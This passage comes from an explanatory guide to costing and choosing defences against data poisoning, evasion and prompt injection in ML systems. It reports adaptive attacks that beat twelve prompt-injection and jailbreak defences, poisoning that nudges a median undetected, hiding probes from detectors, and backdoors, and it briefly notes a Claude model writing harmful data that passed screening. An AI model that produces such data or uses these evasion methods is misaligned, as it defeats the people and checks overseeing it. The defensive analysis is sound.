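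| Per year | Attacks are 0.1% | Attacks are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from attacks prevented | $4,680 | $46,800 |
| Extra ordinary errors | −$12,987 | −$12,870 |
| Extra computing | −$13,000 | −$13,000 |
| Value of the robust model | −$21,307 | $20,930 |

The model loses $188 on average, so the shop would narrowly decide against it. But that decision has a 50% chance of forgoing a $20,930 gain, so finding out the true share first is worth up to about $10,500.

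Finding out could be cheap. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, in which experts carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, the shop should find about ten attacks if the share is 1% and about one if it is 0.1%. At $1 a review, the audit costs $1,000. It puts a ceiling on *p*, as Raff and colleagues describe, only if the auditors can recognise an attack. A seller who writes convincing fakes may fool them too, and the count would then be too low.

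### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

The break-even rule covers a single yes-or-no purchase. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of how much a company should spend when it can choose any amount. Security consultants and researchers often quote its conclusion that a company should spend at most 37% of the loss it expects.

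Let *v* be the vulnerability, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. Let *L* be the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss from a successful one, so that the expected loss is *vL*. If spending *m* dollars lowers the chance of success to *S*(*m*, *v*), then

net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*m*, *v*)] × *L* − *m*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of risk. Here is an invented case with *v* = 50%, *L* = $40,000 and *S* = *v* ÷ (1 + 0.0002*m*):

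| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Residual risk | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $20,000 | $0 |
| $2,500 | 33% | $13,333 | $4,167 |
| $5,000 | 25% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | 17% | $6,667 | $3,333 |
| $20,000 | 10% | $4,000 | −$4,000 |

The best amount to spend is $5,000, which is a quarter of the expected loss and halves the risk. Spending the full $20,000 would make a company much safer but leave it $4,000 worse off, on average, than spending nothing.

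The 37% comes from the shape of *S*, and Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of formulas. In one of them, every extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of success by the same percentage, so *S* = *v*e^(−*km*) for some constant *k*. The best spending is then ln(*kvL*) ÷ *k*. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(*y*) ÷ *y*, where *y* = *kvL*. This share is largest when *y* = e, where it equals 1 ÷ e, or 36.8%. So 37% of expected losses is a maximum for the security budget rather than a target, and the right amount is often well below it.

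The 37% limit also doesn't hold for every defence. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for all formulas that met their conditions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. His counterexamples are threats that a company can remove completely by spending enough. Some of them justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss, or almost 100% if one technical condition is loosened slightly. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that other mathematicians extended the limit to a large range of formulas, but that it can fail outside them.

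Hardware keys for staff show how the limit can fail. If the shop has 40 staff with equally dangerous logins, and each key costs $400 a year and removes $500 of risk, the shop should buy all 40. It would spend $16,000 to prevent $20,000 of losses, which is 80% of the loss prevented, because the fortieth key removes as much risk as the first. Gordon and Loeb point out that fixed costs can also make the limit fail. Their model suits a company that already has basic security and is deciding how much to add.

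A less famous result from Gordon and Loeb may be more useful for defending against poisoning. In the family of formulas with the constant percentage, protecting very vulnerable data becomes so expensive that the best amount to spend can be zero. With one set of figures, they found that a company should spend nothing on protecting data with a vulnerability below about 10% or above about 70%. A team that trains on open web comments might do better to drop them than to guard them.

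### What both models leave out

Both models treat the number of attacks as fixed, whatever the company does, but real attackers respond to defences. If a robust model made the seller give up, it would be worth more than the break-even rule suggests. The seller might also switch to using a stolen login, which would make the robust model worth less.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much effort to make after seeing the defence. The defender's best spending then jumps between nothing and a large amount as the vulnerability changes, and can reach the whole potential loss. The paper finds that the Gordon–Loeb model gives a figure that is too low over a wide range of cases. The jumps make sense when a defence works by making an attack unprofitable. If a top review is worth $800 to the seller, raising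 the cost of the cheapest attack from $200 to $790 achieves nothing, but raising it another $20 may stop the attack.

Attacks also come in bursts, for example when criminals learn of a new weakness. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model this by having each attack temporarily raise the chance of another. In one of their simulations, the background rate is 27 attacks per unit of time, but the average rate is 67.5 because attacks trigger others. They find that spending that rises after an attack does much better than constant spending.

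For the shop, this favours defences it can switch on quickly. Suppose attacks make up 5% of reviews in two weeks of the year and 0.02% in the other fifty. The average is about 0.2%, too low to justify a robust model at the shop's costs. But during those two weeks, the shop would easily benefit enough to justify having staff read every new review before it counts.

An average can also hide a catastrophic loss. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year, the same as a certain loss of $10,000 every year. A company with $2 million in the bank shouldn't treat the two as equal, because the $10 million loss would bankrupt it. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason, and a team that faces one should decide separately how much it would pay to rule it out.

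Finally, a company counts only its own losses. If fake reviews cost the shop $20,000 and its customers $60,000 in useless products, the shop leaves out the $60,000. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a 2015 extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that includes such harm to others. In that model, the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the company by at most 37% of the loss to others, which is $22,200 here. A shop that considers only its own finances has no reason to spend the extra money unless the law or its customers force it to.

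### Cheaper defences around the model

Many defences leave the model alone and change some other term in the sum.

| Defence | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signing data and labels | Chance of success, for data altered after signing | Managing the keys |
| Several labellers per item | Chance of success, for dishonest labels | Paying for more labels |
| Versioned data with rollback | Harm from each success | Storage |
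| Sign-up and rate limits | Number of attacks | Customers who give up |
| Random audits | Uncertainty about the number of attacks | Experts' time |
| Detecting an attacker's probing | Chance of success | False alarms |

Signing data exposes later tampering, but it can't stop data that was already bad when the shop signed it, such as a seller's fake review or a false label from a bribed labeller. If each labeller has their own key, the shop can later find and remove everything a dishonest labeller signed, which reduces the harm.

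**Several labellers.** Suppose 5% of labellers are dishonest and the shop takes a majority vote of three, chosen at random. A fake review then needs at least two dishonest labellers, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The vote also reduces honest mistakes. If each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. This defence, unlike a robust model, can therefore make the system more accurate. However, it triples the labelling bill and fails if labellers collude.

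If the shop takes three weeks to notice poisoning and would need six more to rebuild its data, rolling back to an old version can cut the harm from nine weeks to little more than three. Rollback doesn't help against poisoning that nobody notices.

**Sign-up and rate limits.** Raff and colleagues suggest requiring something like a credit card before anyone can use the model, and stress that the barrier must be harder to beat than the model itself. The barrier also burdens honest people. If a phone check drives away 1% of 20,000 new customers a year, and each would have brought in $15 of profit, the check costs $3,000 a year, even if the software is free.

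Someone who wants to fool a model usually has to probe it with several inputs first. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reported in 2020 that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt against a large deployed system, even when they knew all of its code and models. It recommended that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on an image classifier. Without a detector, all the attacks succeeded, after an average of 7 to 72 queries depending on the attack and the model. They then added simple detectors that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new query was too similar to a stored one. These stopped 51 to 94 of every 100 attacks. They worked better in front of a robust model, which forces an attacker to make more attempts. With one detector,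 35 of 100 white-box attacks got through to the ordinary model and six to the robust one.

An attacker who knows about the detector can hide by sending harmless queries between attack attempts. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts, the white-box attack's success rate against a robust model rose from 7% to 25%, and longer gaps raised it to nearly 100%. However, the attacker has to send all those extra queries and guess how far back the detector's records go. Attackers with many accounts can also spread their attempts across them, so the detector has to compare queries from all users.

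### Four poisoning defences on a $4,000 budget

Suppose poisoning costs the shop $20,000 a year in expected losses, $16,000 of it from fake customer accounts and $4,000 from labellers and other staff. The shop has $4,000 a year to spend. It is considering four defences, and all the figures are invented:

- An account rule that ignores accounts less than six months old. It halves the risk from fake accounts.
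- A filter that reads every new review before training. It removes 60% of the risk from fake accounts.
- Rollback, which reduces the harm from any poisoning by 25%.
- Secured labelling, with three labellers for each item and signed labels. It removes 75% of the risk from staff.

The budget has to cover only the bills for a defence, but its value also depends on lost accuracy, friction and staff time that the shop doesn't charge to the budget.

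| Defence | Risk removed | Bills | Other costs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $9,600 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $5,600 |
| Account rule | $8,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $5,500 |
| Rollback | $5,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Secured labelling | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |

The filter has the highest value, but the shop shouldn't buy it. These figures are for each defence alone, and the defences overlap. With four defences there are only 16 possible combinations, so the shop can check them all. The best ones that fit the budget are:

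| Combination | Bills | Residual risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account rule and rollback | $2,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 |
| Filter and rollback | $4,000 | $7,800 | $7,200 |
| Account rule and filter | $4,000 | $7,200 | $6,300 |

The shop should buy the account rule and rollback, and leave $2,000 of the budget unspent. Adding the filter to these would remove another $3,600 of risk, but the filter's total cost would be $4,000. If the manager instead wanted the lowest possible risk for $4,000, the account rule and the filter would be the better choice, though the shop would give up $1,200 in value.

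Now suppose the shop has its estimates for the two sources of loss the wrong way round. Sellers are bribing labellers, so staff account for $16,000 of the losses and fake accounts for $4,000. The total is still $20,000, and the defences cost and work the same as before.

| Defence | Value if most risk comes from fake accounts | Value if most risk comes from staff |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | $5,600 | −$1,600 |
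| Account rule | $5,500 | −$500 |
| Rollback | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Secured labelling | $0 | $9,000 |

Secured labelling moves from last place to first, and the table's previous top two defences now lose money. The best purchase is secured labelling with rollback, which uses the whole $4,000 and is worth $10,000. Rollback is in both plans because it works however the poison got in, so the shop can buy it now.

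Taken alone, the account rule and secured labelling are worth the same when fake accounts cause $11,600 of the $20,000, or 58%. To choose between them, the shop only has to find out whether fake accounts cause more or less than that. It could start by slipping some reviews it already knows are fake into each labeller's pile and seeing who passes them.

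## Whether a defence keeps working

The shop based its budget on estimates, for example that a filter removes 60% of the risk from fake accounts. If the 60% came from the filter's developers, it may be far too high. They probably tested the filter on fake reviews that people wrote before it existed, and a seller who knows about the filter will write different ones.

An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat is an adaptive attack. The effectiveness of a defence is the percentage by which it cuts the success of such attacks:

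effectiveness = 1 − (success rate of the best adaptive attack ÷ success rate of the best attack with no defence)

If attacks succeed 80% of the time without the filter and 60% of the time when it is in use and the sellers know about it, its effectiveness is 25%. Many papers instead report how much a defence reduces the success rate of a fixed set of older attacks, often called static attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can use those attacks and also try new ones, so static tests usually make a defence look better than it is.

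It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defence, because attackers can read the paper, buy the product or learn by trial and error. Cryptographers have made the same assumption since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 language-model defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

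| Type of defence | Examples | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt, such as repeating the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against each |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard, about 90% or more against the others |
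| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% against MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

For most of the prompt-injection defences, the researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks such as managing a calendar. The static attack was the benchmark's standard template. In the adaptive attack, a second language model proposed wordings, saw how the target reacted and improved them, for up to 800 queries. These are some of the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

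| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect on the static test, but against adaptive attacks MELON's effectiveness is 11% and PIGuard's is 29%. PIGuard also prevents the agent from completing almost half of the ordinary tasks it could do before. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static attack never worked even without a defence, while the adaptive attack worked 75% of the time. Testing a defence on that model with the static attack would therefore have shown an attack success rate of zero, even if the defence did nothing.

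More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. Both people and the search program attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Part of the difference arose because hundreds of people made separate attempts and the program ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Still, a team that tested only with the program would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

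The models in these tests are now more than a year old, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten rather than how much effort that would take. But in the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of only 13 queries with no defence, 20 against MELON and 46 against PIGuard.

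### How the wrong figure changes a ranking

Suppose prompt injection against the shop's refund agent costs $10,000 a year. For $2,000 a year, the shop can buy a detector that performs as MELON did. Or it can limit the agent's refunds, which costs $1,500 in staff time and removes 40% of the risk. The payment software enforces the limit, so it holds no matter what an attacker writes.

| | Detector, by its static result | Detector, by its adaptive result | Refund limit |
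|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | $10,000 | $1,100 | $4,000 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Value | $8,000 | −$900 | $2,500 |

The detector is worth more than three times as much as the limit if the shop values it by its static result, but it loses money under the adaptive result, even before the shop counts the ordinary tasks the agent no longer completes.

The right figure depends on who attacks the shop. A static test is a reasonable guide to how well the detector works against attackers who reuse templates, as many who plant instructions in web pages do. If a share *s* of the $10,000 comes from adaptive attackers, the detector is worth $8,000 − $8,900*s*, and the refund limit becomes the better purchase once *s* passes 62%. That share is likely to grow, because language models can now adapt attacks.

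A buyer can learn a lot by asking a supplier whether the testers knew how the defence worked, how many attempts they had, and how often the same attacks succeeded with the defence switched off. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. If 300 attempts all fail, the success rate of attacks like those is probably below 1%, but the result is not evidence about other kinds of attack.

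### Defences that hold by design

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences, such as CaMeL, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. In these designs, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text. If the shop asks its agent to summarise the week's reviews, the plan contains no refund, and the reviews cannot add one.

However, such an agent can do fewer jobs. If it has to read a complaint to decide whether the customer deserves a refund, the complaint must be able to influence the decision, and a dishonest customer can exploit that.

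The standard form of robust training has also kept working. It searches for new attacks during training, and has given image models real resistance to the kinds of change it searches for. Training on a fixed list of old attacks fails against new ones.

### Poisoning defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have also broken defences against backdoors and against poisoning in federated learning. Nasr and colleagues list papers from 2020 to 2024 that did this. In one of them, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) reactivated backdoors that defences had supposedly removed.

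In an earlier example, the median largely cancelled the influence of one hostile hospital. A poisoner who knows that the defence uses the median can still shift it slightly without standing out. Suppose nine honest hospitals send changes of 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.18, so the median is 0.10. A tenth hospital that sends 100 moves the median to 0.11, but its number is easy to spot. If it sends 0.18 instead, it moves the median just as far and looks like an honest hospital. Over 100 rounds of training, shifts of 0.01 could add up to 1.

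Filters on training data have done badly too. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) did not test the removal of suspicious training records because earlier research had shown that it wasn't robust. More recently, a Claude model learned to write harmful data that passed screening.

In *AMULET*, a software library for testing defences, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report a good result for a text filter. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and planted a backdoor triggered by a nonsense word. With 67 poisoned reviews among 67,349, the backdoor worked 98% of the time. A filter that deletes words to which a language model gives a low probability cut this to 8%. With the filter, the model's accuracy was about two points lower at most of the poisoning levels tested.

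The filter removed the nonsense word from every input, so most of the remaining 8% may be ordinary mistakes. But such filters are designed to detect nonsense words. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose an ordinary phrase instead. Waheed and colleagues didn't test that, so the 8% is a static result.

Unlearning is a possible repair after an attack. It adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular data. This takes much less compute than retraining from scratch without that data, but retraining is safer, because tests on language models have often found that unlearning hid the data's influence rather than removing it. Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, could bring "forgotten" material back. They studied the removal of knowledge rather than poison, but a team that unlearns a poisoned batch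 should still check for the backdoor after every later change to the model.

### More poison against private training

An attacker who knows the defence can also add more poison. Waheed and colleagues tested this on the film-review model, using differentially private training, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

| Poisoned reviews | Backdoor success, ordinary training | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
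|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training would look like an excellent defence in a test with 67 poisoned reviews, but useless in one with 3,367. It limits the influence of each record, but thousands of records that push the model in the same direction can still overcome it. It therefore works better alongside a cap on what each account can contribute. Private training reduced accuracy by up to two points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

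Private training also comes with a proof that one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, leaving aside the tiny chance of failure that the definition allows. It follows that *k* records can change the probability by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε), so an attacker who wants to multiply it by τ has to control at least ln(τ) ÷ ε records. Raising the chance of a bad result from 1% to 50% means τ = 50, which takes at least four records at ε = 1, but one record might be enough at ε = 8.

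At ε = 1, the proof guarantees that no attacker can succeed with three poisoned records. The defence withstood 67 in the experiment, but an attacker who designed the poison for this defence might succeed with fewer. Other studies have found that private models can be easier to poison than ordinary ones, so a team shouldn't count on much more protection than the proof guarantees without testing its own model.

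### A guarantee from voting

A certified defence against poisoning guarantees that a prediction will stay the same if an attacker alters at most *k* training records. One way to get such a guarantee is to train many models on separate data and let them vote. The shop could do it in three steps:

1. Assign each customer account to one of 11 groups by a fixed rule that uses only the account number, so that a new account never moves an old one to another group.
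2. Train a separate model on each group's reviews, using the same settings and random numbers each time.
3. Have all 11 models judge each new review, and accept the majority's answer.

Suppose nine models classify a review as fake and two as genuine. A hostile account is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Three hostile accounts can change the vote to 6–5 at most, so the answer is certain to remain "fake". Four could make it 5–6, which would change the answer to "genuine".

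In general, if the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, then *k* hostile accounts can at worst leave them with *a* − *k* and *b* + *k*. The answer survives if

*a* − *k* > *b* + *k*, which means *k* < (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2.

The argument holds whatever the hostile accounts write and whatever the attacker knows, so an adaptive attack can't break it. The number of reviews each account posts doesn't matter either, because the shop divided its data by account. If it had divided the data by review, one account with 50 reviews could change all 11 votes.

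The guarantee applies only to the data that the shop has divided. A bribed labeller who works on reviews from every group could change every vote. The supplier of the pretrained language model could too, if all 11 models start from it. The guarantee also doesn't cover evasion, because a seller can still write a review that fools most of the models.

### When the guarantee is worth its cost

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from less data. With 5,000 reviews a week and 11 groups, each model gets about 455. To withstand the seller's 50 accounts, the shop would need at least 101 models that all agreed, and each would learn from only about 50 reviews.

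Total training time may not rise much, because each review still trains only one model, but the shop has to run 101 models on every new review. Duddu and colleagues describe a form of private training that avoids running them all, by having several "teacher" models vote on the labels used to train a single "student" model. The student would keep the poisoning guarantee only if the poison couldn't change any of those labels.

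Unlike ordinary training, voting can protect better with more clean data. A shop that doubles its data can double the number of groups without shrinking them, and then withstand about twice as many hostile accounts.

The guarantee suits a threat model in which the attacker can control only a few sources, each source has plenty of data, and a wrong answer would do serious harm. Suppose 21 hospitals each train a model to read scans, the models vote on each scan, and the hospitals want protection even if an attacker takes over two of them. They test the vote on 1,000 scans. It is right on 900, and on 700 of those the correct answer leads by at least five votes. Whatever the two hostile hospitals put in their data, the vote will still be right on at least those 700 scans.

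If one model trained on all the hospitals' data would be right on 940 scans, getting the guarantee lowers accuracy by four percentage points. The hospitals can use the break-even rule for robust models to weigh that loss against the harm from poisoning. A guarantee against three accounts gives the shop little protection, because a seller can buy 50.

### Defences that undo each other

A defence can also stop working because the team adds another one. Watermarking a model means training it to give planned wrong answers to a set of secret inputs. If a rival's model gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of copying. The watermark is in effect a backdoor that the owner plants, so defences that suppress backdoors can suppress watermarks too.

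For *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 small image classifiers to look for conflicts between defences. Duddu and colleagues later tested 30 more pairs of defences. The table shows some of the conflicts they found.

| Pair of defences | Measure | One defence alone | Both together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
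| Watermark and private training | Planned answers given | 97–99% | 12–36% | Szyller and Asokan |
| Watermark and robust training | Accuracy under attack, pictures of clothes | 69% | 51% | Szyller and Asokan |
| Watermark and robust training | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 65% | Szyller and Asokan |
| Watermark, then fine-tuning to remove backdoors | Planned answers given, pictures of clothes | 99.9% | 10.2% | Duddu and colleagues |
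| Robust training, then pruning to remove backdoors | Accuracy under attack, pictures of clothes | 77% | 46% | Duddu and colleagues |
| Robust training, then pruning to remove backdoors | Accuracy under attack, faces | 37% | 0% | Duddu and colleagues |

Pruning deletes the parts of a model that seem to hold the backdoor. Duddu and colleagues suspect that these parts also hold what the model learned from robust training.

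Robust training also erased a different kind of watermark, which lets a dataset's owner recognise models trained on the data. A company that buys marked data and trains a robust model may therefore unintentionally make the data untraceable.

Changing the settings seldom helped. Szyller and Asokan found no setting that kept both defences strong. They restored most of the watermark by applying private training only to the ordinary data, but it is unclear whether the privacy guarantee still holds for a model trained this way.

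Duddu and colleagues tested 30 pairs of defences and found that eight conflicted, one of which they fixed by adjusting the settings. Their method predicts a conflict if the later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one depends on, as backdoor removal does to a watermark, or if both act at the same stage and the later one overwrites the earlier one's changes. With the adjusted settings, the method was right about 28 of the 30 pairs, though it missed the conflict between pruning and robust training. The simpler rule that defences are compatible if they act at different stages missed all eight of the original conflicts.

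### New openings for other attacks

A defence against one attack can make another attack easier. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys research on these side effects. Robust training makes membership inference easier, because the model memorises altered versions of its training records and its responses to the originals become more distinctive. Removing outliers from the training data can expose other people's records, because the retrained model memorises some records that the original model did not. The outlier filter can also remove too many records from minority groups, because those records look unusual.

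Later measurements suggest that the size of these effects varies a lot. Waheed and colleagues tested whether robust training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex, and found that on census data the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two points. Robust training had a larger effect on model extraction. On a set of face photographs, stronger robust training raised the agreement between a stolen copy and the original model from 88% to nearly 100%, although the original also became less accurate.

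If a defence against one attack increases the risk from another, a team should subtract that increase from the defence's value. For example, if robust training removes $6,000 of evasion risk from a hospital's model but adds $4,000 of privacy risk, it is worth $2,000 before subtracting the cost of the training.

### When layers help

Security teams expect every defence to fail sometimes, so they use several and make the attacker beat them all. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) recommends doing the same against poisoning, by combining machine-learning defences with access control, monitoring and a record of who changed which data. It also suggests collecting data at random times and places, so that an attacker can't easily predict what will end up in the training set.

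On this view, a defence that adaptive attackers can beat may still be worth having because it slows them down. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues partly supports this. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%, so a success took about 250 attempts instead of nine. But with one version of GPT-5, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%.

How much layering defences helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops 60% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 6.4% of attacks get through (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If every attack that beats one layer beats them all, 40% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

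Similar defences tend to fail together. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were language classifiers of the same kind, trained on similar collections of known attacks, and combining filters did not stop the adaptive attacks. Facebook's layers were more likely to fail separately because each examined something different. Even layers this different can share a weak point. For example, if one staff login can switch off all of the shop's defences, an attacker who steals it can disable every layer.

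Layered defences also need a limit on attempts. An attacker with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt has a 28% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts, and a 96% chance in 50. If the shop closes an account after five suspicious reviews, a seller with one account is limited to five attempts, but a seller with ten accounts can make 50.

Before paying for a second filter, the shop can test whether it fails independently of the first. Suppose each filter stops 900 of 1,000 test attacks. If their failures were independent, the second filter would stop about 90 of the 100 attacks that got past the first. If 70 of those 100 also get past the second, it stops only 30.

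## Why one checklist does not fit every system

The shop has put a lot of work into choosing its defences. It could instead have adopted every defence on a baseline checklist, a fixed list for all systems of the same class. Governments and security groups have published several lists for AI systems, though most leave more to the team's judgement than a fixed list would.

### The lists a team is likely to meet

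The best-known checklist is OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs). *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), published on 3 August, ranks risks and suggests defences for each.

| 2026 | Risk | Meaning | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Planted instructions steer the model | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data | 2 |
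| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model or component from outside is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker changes the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone overloads the system or runs up its computing bill | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a wrong answer | 9 |
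| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other text meant only for the model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index used to look up documents has flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and a set of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for one-quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports OWASP's explanation that teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack seldom did much damage. Misinformation came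 near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. It often occurs without an attacker, so it needs different defences from the other risks.

OWASP has had a Top 10 for AI agents, separate from its LLM list, since December 2025. Neither list is meant to be complete. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends the LLM list for quick awareness and notes that it deliberately omits some threats.

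The UK government's January 2025 *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe it as voluntary. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which used it as the basis for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The UK plans to update its code to match.

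The standard also has 13 principles, each with several provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that an earlier version had 72 trackable items. Developers have to document where they got public training data, because they may discover poison in it only after training. They also have to publish hashes of any model components they share, and repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback. ETSI requires a recovery plan but only recommends some useful measures, such as ensuring that operators can restore a known good state.

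The EU AI Act is the only one of these with the force of law, and its cybersecurity duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU Council. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July that the change was in force. A European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply the technical detail. It was still a draft in summer 2026, when DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) invited comments until 15 July.

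### The case for a single list

The argument for giving every team the same list has four premises, one of which is that most teams have no specialist in attacks on machine learning. The AI Exchange attributes the poor state of existing guidance to "the general lack of expertise in AI security in the industry". The STRIDE experiments showed that beginners who search for threats on their own miss many of them, and a list gives them some of what experts know.

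Some defences are cheap and nearly always useful. For example, comparing a downloaded model with its published hash takes a few minutes. If the check costs $50 a year in staff time, a $500 study of whether to do it would waste money.

The third argument for a single checklist is that attackers take the easiest opening, so closing the common ones will stop many of them. This holds only if different systems have the same easy openings. Almost every company has staff logins that someone could steal, but few train a model on reviews from strangers.

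Auditors, customers and insurers need something they can check. An auditor can quickly confirm that a developer publishes hashes. But only an expert can judge whether a team's estimate of the chance of poisoning is sensible, and a buyer comparing six suppliers would have to judge six estimates.

### Evidence from Cyber Essentials

Ordinary cybersecurity offers some evidence on whether short checklists work. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks, covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. According to DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, and a higher level adds independent testing.

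In the UK government's 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier official figure of 80% fewer claims. CyberSmart, which sells certification, also reports that 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack, but this is weaker evidence because it is only an opinion.

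The insurance figures compare organisations that chose to get certified with those that didn't. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, had a certificate. The certified organisations were probably more careful than the rest to begin with.

Suppose that certification has no effect at all, and that 0.5% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 95% of the certified organisations are careful, but only 30% of the others are, the claim rates are

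- certified: 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.725%, and
- not certified: 0.30 × 0.5% + 0.70 × 5% = 3.65%.

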